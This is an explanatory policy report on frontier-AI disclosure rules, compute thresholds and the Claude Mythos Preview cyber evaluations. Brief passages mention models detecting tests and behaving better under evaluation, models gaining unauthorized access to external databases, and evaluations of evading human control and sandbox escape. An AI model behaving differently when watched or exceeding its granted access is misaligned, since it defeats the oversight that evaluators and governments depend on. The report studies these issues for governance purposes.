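# Which Disclosures by Frontier AI Developers Could Trigger a Government Decision

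## What developers report to governments, and when a report can change a decision

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build most of these models know things about them that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how much computing went into training, how the models perform on tests of hacking or weapons work, how hard they would be to steal, and what has already gone wrong. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have passed laws and negotiated voluntary agreements under which developers disclose some of this information.

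A disclosure is decision-relevant when something it could reveal would change what the recipient does. Officials would, for example, delay a release, open an investigation, or lift a restriction they would otherwise keep. Many accurate disclosures don't meet this standard, for reasons that tend to recur. The case for disclosure usually rests on the reasonable idea that governments must understand AI before they can govern it, but a government can understand something well and still act as it would have without the information.

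### What the rules ask for

Six quantities or facts, the reported variables, account for most of the reporting.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. It costs money and tends to rise with capability, and governments have mostly used it to decide which developers their rules cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, notes that companies may estimate compute for budgeting before training starts.

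Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and the ones that worry governments mostly concern dangerous tasks. Developers publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and also describes its safeguards. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated the models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Such results come later than a compute estimate, because a model must exist before anyone can test it, but they show much more directly how dangerous the model is.

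Security posture is how well a developer protects its models and systems from theft, intrusion and misuse. The most important things to protect are a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. An incident report is a notice that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm or an unauthorized act. Release plans cover when a developer will release a model, to whom, and whether it will publish the weights, which it cannot take back. Internal deployment, or internal use, is the developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before release.

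The EU AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces on general-purpose models, has the widest reach over these variables. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for reports on compute, security measures and test results until President Trump rescinded it. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers have also made voluntary commitments, chiefly under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments signed at the 2024 Seoul summit.

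| Reported variable | When a value first exists | Laws and agreements that ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | EU AI Act; Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) |
| Capability evaluations | Once there is a model to test | EU AI Act; SB 53 (summaries); Executive Order 14110 (rescinded); Seoul commitments |
| Security posture | At any time | EU AI Act; SB 53 (in the published safety framework); Executive Order 14110 (rescinded); G7 code; Seoul commitments |
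| Incidents | After the event | EU AI Act; California, New York and Illinois laws |
| Release plans | Before release | US 30-day review window; EU AI Act and SB 53 (release details) |
| Internal use | When staff start using the model | SB 53 (summaries of the developer's own risk assessments) |

More statutes cover incidents than any other kind of disclosure, and internal use is covered least. To improve coverage of internal use, Fist, Khan and colleagues begin *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by recommending more government visibility into automated AI research, which mostly happens inside the companies. Coverage of incidents is also patchy outside the places in the table. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for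 reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Mandatory incident reporting to the US Congress was still only a prospect after the November 2026 elections. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counted it among the measures that might win a supermajority.

### What a report is worth to someone who must decide

Intelligence agencies had to rank possible reports long before AI regulators did. In *A Value for Information*, a Cold War paper the CIA later declassified, Oldham asked whether the United States gained more from knowing the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or of Soviet interceptors. The answer mattered for deciding which collection systems to buy and how to use them.

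The general theory comes from statistics. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, treated an experiment as something a decision maker might pay for. Their method works backwards. Take each result the experiment could produce, work out what the decision maker would then believe, and pick the act with the smallest expected loss given that belief. Then average those smallest losses over all the results, weighting each by its probability. The value of information is the gap between this average and the loss the decision maker would expect from choosing straight away. With acts a, states of the world s, results z and losses L:

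V = minₐ E( L(a, s) ) − E( minₐ E( L(a, s) | z ) )

The outer average in the second term is over the possible results. The choice of act is inside that average because the decision maker chooses after seeing the result, and all the information's value comes from being able to do so. If one act has the smallest expected loss whatever the result, the inner minimum is always that act's expected loss. Averaging over the results then gives the act's original expected loss, so V is zero and the information has no value for that decision, even if it changes the decision maker's beliefs a great deal.

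Ronald Howard developed the idea of the value of information in a 1966 paper. He asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant who could tell it for certain the lowest bid its competitors will make. No real test can be worth more than that amount.

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a developer to release a model or to delay the release. In this made-up example, the model has a 0.05 probability of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 in arbitrary units. Delay prevents that harm but always causes a loss of 10, because users and the company go without the model's benefits. The expected loss from release is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than 10, so the government allows the release. It would delay only if it put the probability of danger above 0.1, where the two losses are equal.

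Suppose a capability evaluation flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It then raises an alarm 13.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.8 from dangerous models plus 0.95 × 0.1 from safe ones). Most alarms are false, but the probability of danger after an alarm is 0.04 / 0.135, or about 30%. That is well over the threshold for delay, so the government delays. After a clear result, the probability drops to about 1% and the government releases the model. The expected loss is 1.35 from delays (13.5% of 10) plus 1 from dangerous models that the test misses (1% of 100). The total is 2.35, which is 2.65 less than without the test.

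A weaker test flags 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. If it flags a model, the probability that the model is dangerous rises by nearly half, from 5% to 7.3%. That is still below 10%, so the government releases the model whether or not the test flags it.

| | Good test (80% / 10%) | Weak test (60% / 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm | 13.5% | 41% |
| Probability of danger after an alarm | 29.6% | 7.3% |
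| Probability of danger after a clear result | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Best act after an alarm | Delay | Release |
| Best act after a clear result | Release | Release |
| Expected loss | 2.35 | 5 |
| Value of the test | 2.65 | 0 |

If the government knew for certain which models were dangerous, it would delay only those, and its expected loss would fall from 5 to 0.5. Perfect information would therefore be worth 4.5 here, and the good test provides a bit more than half of that value.

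The weak test can still help some governments. If a government already put the danger at 8%, an alarm would raise its estimate to about 11.5%, and it would delay. The test has some value to anyone whose starting belief is between roughly 7% and 14%, and none to anyone outside that range. For the good test, the range is much wider, about 1.4% to 33%. Whether a report can change a decision therefore depends on what the recipient believed beforehand and stands to lose, as well as on the report itself.

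### Five tests for a disclosure

The example assumes an idealized case in which the result arrives before the release, the government knows how good the test is, nobody has doctored the result, the government can order a delay, and it does so whenever delay is the better choice. Dropping these assumptions one at a time gives five questions to ask of any disclosure.

1. Is it timely? Suppose the good test's result arrives when half the harm from a dangerous model has already happened. Delay (by now really a withdrawal) can save only the remaining 50. The expected loss rises by 4% × 50 = 2, to 4.35, and the value of the test falls from 2.65 to 0.65. Once about two-thirds of the harm has happened, even a true alarm no longer justifies the cost of withdrawing the model, and the value is zero. A leading variable, which changes before the harm does, has an advantage here over a lagging one such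 as an incident count.

2. Can the recipient interpret it? Say officials receive an alarm and cannot tell whether the good test or the weak one produced it, with each equally likely. They should treat it as the output of a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 25% of safe ones, and such a test is worth 0.775. If they knew each time which test they were looking at, the average value would be 1.325. The missing line about method costs them over 40% of the value.

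3. Can anyone check it? If a developer quietly withholds half its alarms, the value of the good test halves as well. Withholding need not involve lying, since a company can also test less thoroughly, or decide for itself that a rule does not apply to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that left firms to judge whether they were in scope, with widespread non-compliance as the result.

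4. Does the recipient have power to act? With no authority to delay, the government releases the model after every result, and the best test in the world is worth nothing to it.

5. Has anyone fixed the response in advance? Officials who must first argue about what an alarm means may act on only some alarms, or act late. If they act on half of them, half the value goes.

Bommasani and colleagues address something like the first three questions when they discuss which quantities should determine who falls under a rule. They compare determination time (when a quantity first becomes measurable), measurability (whether people agree on how to measure it) and external verifiability (whether outsiders can measure it too). Compute does well on the first two and poorly on the last, because an outsider would have to monitor the developer's computers. Outsiders can in principle reproduce a capability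 evaluation, but only once the model exists, and Bommasani and colleagues describe evaluation methods as immature and ad hoc. They also mention evidence that models can often detect tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test is less sensitive than reported, and neither the developer nor the government may know by how much.

Critics have pressed SB 53 hardest on verification. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law holds companies to their own published commitments but has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Governor Newsom has since signed two laws, in September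 2026, one setting standards for independent verification organizations and one creating a registry of AI evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether evaluators should work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, a difficulty that neither law obviously removes.

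The legislature deliberately limited officials' power to act under SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what was dropped along the way, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. The final text also replaced rulemaking by the attorney general with recommendations from the state's Department of Technology to the legislature. A disclosure law that grants no authority to delay or withdraw a model relies on its recipient having some other means of acting. Bommasani and colleagues argue that agencies could often act on AI incident reports under laws not specific to AI, and a government can also pressure a company informally.

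The fifth question differs from the others because the answer need not be yes in Raiffa and Schlaifer's theory, where the decision maker picks the best act after seeing each result and needs no rule set beforehand. In practice, governments need time to decide, so a report that arrives two weeks before a release is early enough for an agency with a plan but too late for one without. But a predefined response, meaning an official action tied in advance to a stated value, can be worse than no response. If the government in the example bound itself to delay on every alarm from the weak test, its expected loss would rise from 5 to 6.1, because many of the delays would be pointless. A fixed response repeats any error in the report that triggers it. A disclosure that fails only the fifth question may therefore still change a decision, while one that fails the fourth can do so only by informing somebody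 else.

### The evidence dilemma

Reporting laws such as SB 53 are largely a response to what the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can improve suddenly, before scientists have had time to study them. If a government acts early on limited evidence, its measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

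*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that policy need not wait for observed harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. It cites the Stern Review on climate change, commissioned by the British government, which used economic models to estimate that acting would cost about 1% of world output a year, against long-run losses of 5% or more from failing to act. The report also recommends rules that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a blueprint for this kind of measure.

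The worked example helps show who would gain from that. A government that puts the harm at 100 releases by default and pays for tests that might stop the release. Someone who puts the harm at 300 would delay once the probability of danger passed 3.3%, so at 5% they delay by default. The good test is worth 5.65 to them, more than twice its value to the first government, because a clear result lets them release most models safely. The same report is therefore useful to both. But anyone who puts the harm below about 34 will release whatever the good test finds, and anyone who puts it above about 865 will delay whatever it finds. More evidence of this quality would not bring those two people to agree, and some of the dispute over AI policy is probably like this.

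By November 2026, some of the missing evidence had arrived. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, restated the dilemma a year after SB 53 passed. It reported that models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases, so some once-hypothetical risks were now documented. The report still presents SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma. In its account, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies verify the claims, and the results inform later policy.

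The decision in that last step is what law to write next, which takes months or years. A report can arrive in time to help a legislature and still be useless to an official who has to decide about a release on Friday. Collecting evidence also does not resolve the dilemma, because a government that responds to uncertainty with reporting rules alone has chosen to wait for now. That may well be the right choice, and the evidence makes it a better-informed one, but a sudden jump in capabilities would leave this government in much the same position as one that had waited without collecting evidence.

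### Other reasons to collect reports

Many disclosures were never supposed to trigger anything, and it would be unfair to judge them only by the five tests.

The most obvious other purpose of reporting is learning. An incident reporting system can turn up hazards that no regulator thought to list, and many minor reports may together show a pattern that no single one would. Bommasani and colleagues add that governments need to know about the AI systems they buy, and that a regulator with few staff can assign them better when it knows which developers are careless. This information has value in Raiffa and Schlaifer's sense, but the decisions it would inform lie in the future and nobody can name them yet. That makes its value hard to estimate and easy to exaggerate, since almost any report could turn out useful one day. The costs are easier to see. The California report cites an estimate of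 billions of dollars over ten years for administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, although it says the benefits probably far exceed that. It also warns that overly broad criteria bury the important reports, and recommends starting with a narrow list of harms.

A disclosure requirement can work by deterrence, because a developer that must disclose its test results may fix problems before anyone sees them. The standard theory leaves this effect out, since it assumes that what is being tested does not respond to the test. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, a management science paper, uses game theory to drop that assumption, because competitors may change their behavior in response to what someone else sets out to learn. In the worked example, if the prospect of disclosure led developers to repair half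 their dangerous models before release, the probability of danger would fall to 0.025 and the expected loss from 5 to 2.5. That is nearly as good as the best test in the example, and it requires no action by officials.

A company that expects an alarm to cause a delay has a reason not to run the test, or to run it badly. Reporting systems elsewhere have this problem even when the law requires reporting; Bommasani and colleagues mention low compliance in reporting adverse reactions to vaccines. US aviation addresses it by letting pilots and others file confidential reports on safety incidents with NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration but does not regulate airlines. A recipient with no power to punish fails the fourth test, but it may receive many more reports as a result. This suggests keeping two channels for AI, because the reports that trigger action may not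 be the ones people file candidly.

For the public to hold developers accountable, people outside government need to see what developers disclose. Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms, and the California report gives this as a reason to publish by default and keep only sensitive details, such as specific vulnerabilities and trade secrets, for officials. Developers still leave much unpublished. The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers scored on average 47% for openness about risks, 31% for what they do to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. Publishing a commitment also lets an employee, a reporter or a state attorney general hold the company to it, which is roughly how SB 53 works without routine inspections.

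The standard objection to disclosure is that publishing information can replace action, which some scholars call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure alone neither repairs a harm nor prevents the next one. They propose a concrete plan for how officials will analyze what developers disclose and base future decisions on it. A government can write such a plan before developers disclose anything.

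## Training compute thresholds in the United States and the European Union

American and European rules on training compute require developers to disclose test results, security measures and other information to officials if they train a model with more than a certain number of operations. Developers below that threshold have to disclose little or nothing. A compute figure could in theory also lead officials to question a particular model or hold back its release, but there is no public case of this so far in the United States or the European Union.

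### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these models partly by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, or evading human control. That definition can't be applied to a model that doesn't exist yet, so until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

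Companies above the compute threshold had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order also called for rules requiring cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model.

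The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected the first answers through a mandatory survey issued in January 2024. It then proposed regular reporting in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations within six months would email the bureau by the next quarterly deadline. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would then have 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

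Under this timetable, a training run could have ended before the bureau received answers about it. A company that decided on 16 April to start a three-month run on 1 May would not have had to file until 15 July. Even if the bureau had sent its questions the same day, the answers could have arrived as late as mid-August.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It therefore expected to learn mostly about companies' plans at first.

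Section 4.2 named no amount of compute, test result or security failing that would lead Commerce to act, for example by stopping a training run or delaying a release. The legal basis helps explain this. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping American industry able to supply the military, which lets the President demand information from companies. In keeping with that purpose, the bureau said officials would use the data to judge whether they needed to stimulate the development of these models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defense manufacturers, and whether to invest in countering dangerous capabilities. The section's one mention of wider powers, the President's emergency economic authority, covered only the provisions on foreign use of American cloud services.

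A company that reported more than 10²⁶ operations would only have received a set of questions, and they would have been the same whether it reported 1.1 × 10²⁶ or 5 × 10²⁶. An alarming red-team result might still have led an official to call the company or warn another agency, but the companies' answers were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether this ever happened.

The rule never took effect. In November 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the public AI policy tracker AGORA, still listed it as a proposal. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which he cited that December in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).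 Federal policy has since turned to a classified threshold for cyber capability, under an order that the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The 10²⁶ threshold remains in state law in California and New York. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Which companies these laws should cover is still unsettled, and Ziosi lists the question among the design choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

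### Presumption, notice and rebuttal in the EU

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on other criteria in an annex to the Act.

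The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run and to notify then if the estimate is over 10²⁵. A developer with a lower estimate must keep tracking compute throughout the model's life, including any training after release, so a model can cross the threshold when it is already on sale. The notice gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how the developer arrived at it.

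Along with the notice, a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and can offer actual or forecast benchmark scores as evidence. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because it holds that a model still has systemic risks even if they are being reduced. The extra duties apply until the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the argument. After that, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

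When the Commission judges a rebuttal, it considers how far the model exceeds 10²⁵, so the amount of compute can influence the decision, something it could never do under the American order. The Commission also compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice. As the best models improve, a developer just over the threshold should find it easier to show that its model is not among them.

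Developers of classified models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers of open models also lose some exemptions, and the Commission must publish a list of the classified models. The developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and can request a model's recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that fails to notify the Commission also risks a fine, and the Commission can designate its model anyway.

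### How to count the operations

The Commission accepts two methods. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilization, or the average share of that peak the chips achieve. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and utilization of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, well above the Commission's rough minimum of 10²³ for a general-purpose model and far below 10²⁵.

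A hypothetical run nearer the frontier might use 20,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilization. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the total is 20,000 × 5.184 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but would not have had to report the run to the Commerce Department. The table varies the number of chips and the utilization.

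| H100 chips, for 60 days | Utilization | Compute | Above the EU line (10²⁵)? | Above the US line (10²⁶)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 35% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 5,000 | 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 40% | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 50,000 | 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only by five percentage points of utilization, which a developer has to guess before the run. The Commission allows for this by accepting estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 9.0 × 10²⁴ and doesn't notify could therefore have a true total of nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵. This matters only to developers close to the threshold, whose estimates can be off by more than their distance from it.

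The other method estimates compute from the model's size and training data. For a standard large language model, which uses every parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), the Commission uses C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If its developer had reported 4.1 × 10²⁵ from its chips, the two results would agree within the Commission's margin. An auditor with access to both sets of records could use one to check the other.

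The total also depends on how operations are counted. The Commerce Department would have counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a developer that counted it as one would have reported half as much compute. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. H100s run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic behind the 989 trillion figure, so switching to 8-bit can about double the compute counted for the same chips and training time without making the model twice as good.

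The largest gaps come from the rules on what to include. A developer must count the operations used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, it also need not count the larger model's training. A developer that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a large model and 5 × 10²⁴ on a distilled copy has a second model at half the EU threshold, although much of the copy's capability may have come from the first model. The Commission could still designate the copy, but the compute figure would give no one a reason to examine it.

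### How well compute tracks capability now

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual reference point for the EU threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind AI models, had counted more than 30 models at that scale by June 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models would probably pass the threshold within months. The threshold was meant to identify the most advanced models, but it now covers dozens, many of them presumably ordinary by current standards.

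Training compute has also become a less reliable way to rank the capabilities of models above the threshold. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. For GPT-5, OpenAI had used a smaller base model and put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. If GPT-4.5 was above 10²⁶ and GPT-5 below it, a law like SB 53 would treat the older and weaker model as a frontier model and leave out its successor. OpenAI would still be covered because of GPT-4.5, which is an argument for rules that apply to companies.

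Reinforcement learning counts toward the training compute total, though developers may find it harder to forecast because they can continue it after the main run. Inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it, does not count. Newer models can work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. Two customers with different budgets can therefore get quite different capabilities from the same model, even though its training compute figure is the same for both.

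Outsiders cannot properly test these claims for the closed models of 2026, because the developers don't publish the chip counts, training times or token counts needed to estimate training compute. There are also no public estimates to rely on. The Commission may have better figures, but they come from the developers.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

The main arguments about compute thresholds date from 2024, before most of this evidence existed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that a developer can count it before training ends. They also thought it hard to hide or game, since a developer that cuts compute to escape a rule usually gets a weaker model. They proposed a threshold as a first filter to bring a model to officials' attention, with evaluations then determining what safeguards it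 needs, and did not claim that compute measures danger well.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, responded to this kind of policy in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that lawmakers who set a fixed threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict what models will do at a given scale. Smaller models were already outperforming larger, older ones, and developers were improving models in ways that added little to training compute. She recommended thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also objected to the compute thresholds in her response to the Commerce proposal, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024).

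Hooker's predictions have held up well. GPT-5 is close to the case she had in mind, and the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations has aged as poorly as she expected. But this only partly weakens Heim and Koessler's position, because a filter can rank models badly and still be useful if it lets few dangerous ones through. Wrongly including a model leads to some unnecessary paperwork and testing, which is usually less harmful than missing a dangerous one.

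That defence works only up to a point. In the previous section's example, even the good test was useful only to a government that already put the probability of danger between about 1.4% and 33%. If a compute threshold is low enough to cover many models with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, the government will require tests that cannot change what it does about them. This becomes more likely as more ordinary models pass 10²⁵, which is a better reason to raise the threshold than its age. A threshold can also miss models worth testing, and that error is harder to fix by changing the number. A distilled model, or one that gains most of its ability from inference, could have a probability of danger in the useful range with training compute well below any threshold that regulators would consider.

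Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute is also weaker than it was, because the rescission of Biden's order ended the reports on computing clusters along with those on models. Governments could address this. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that verifying compute would mean monitoring the developer's computers, and the cluster reports would have provided a rough version of that. A cluster at the order's reporting threshold could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, it would need 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An official who knew only that a company had one such cluster could have rejected a claim that it performed 10²⁷ operations in a month, or asked why it had reported no large run all year.

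### Changes to the line, and decisions that followed from it

The Commission can amend the EU threshold by itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and in September 2026 the threshold in Article 51 was still 10²⁵.

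*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, MLex, 2026) reports that the same internal note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for designating models by means other than the compute threshold. Those criteria are the Act's main way of covering dangerous models trained with relatively little compute. For now, the Act therefore relies on the compute presumption more than legislators may have intended. Leaving the threshold unchanged has some merit, because developers plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. Bertuzzi presents the choice as one between adaptability and legal predictability.

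The clearest effect of a compute figure is on how a developer is classified. In the EU, a developer that reports 1.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations instead of 9 × 10²⁴ comes under different legal duties without any official having to decide anything. This is a predefined response, and the EU figure passes the test of whether a different value would have led to a different official outcome. The European Commission says that its AI Office has received information from developers since 2025 and held technical discussions with them about how they assess and reduce risks. Those discussions follow from classification, and there is no public case in which the amount of compute led officials to delay, restrict or withdraw a model.

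A notice from one of the largest companies is unlikely to trigger a decision, because the AI Office already expects the next flagship models from OpenAI and Google to exceed 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A notice is more useful when it comes from a company that officials have not been watching. If an unfamiliar firm files an estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁵ before it starts training, the AI Office learns of a new developer and has until the end of the run to arrange testing and ask about security.

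## Claude Mythos Preview: published capability tests that led officials to act

A training compute figure can determine which rules apply to a developer, but capability tests have come closer to changing what officials do about a particular model. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 with evidence that it could find and exploit software flaws far better than earlier models. The same day, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of several large banks about the model.

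Anthropic also announced that it would not release the model to the public, which makes it harder to tell how much the test results alone influenced officials.

### What Anthropic and UK AISI reported

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that a program's developers don't know about, so no fix exists yet. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of them in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Maintainers had already fixed both. A week later, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) reported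 that maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of all the serious flaws the model had found.

The model was also much better at turning flaws into attacks. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working attacks on the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. These numbers need some discounting because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test left out some of Firefox's defenses and almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. Outside testers also found that the model could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software.

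The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own tests and published the results after the announcement. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems after someone had given it access to the network.

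Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could fix their software before similar models became widely available.

### What officials did

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury's headquarters on 7 April. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system as a whole, which was worth making clear because the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time.

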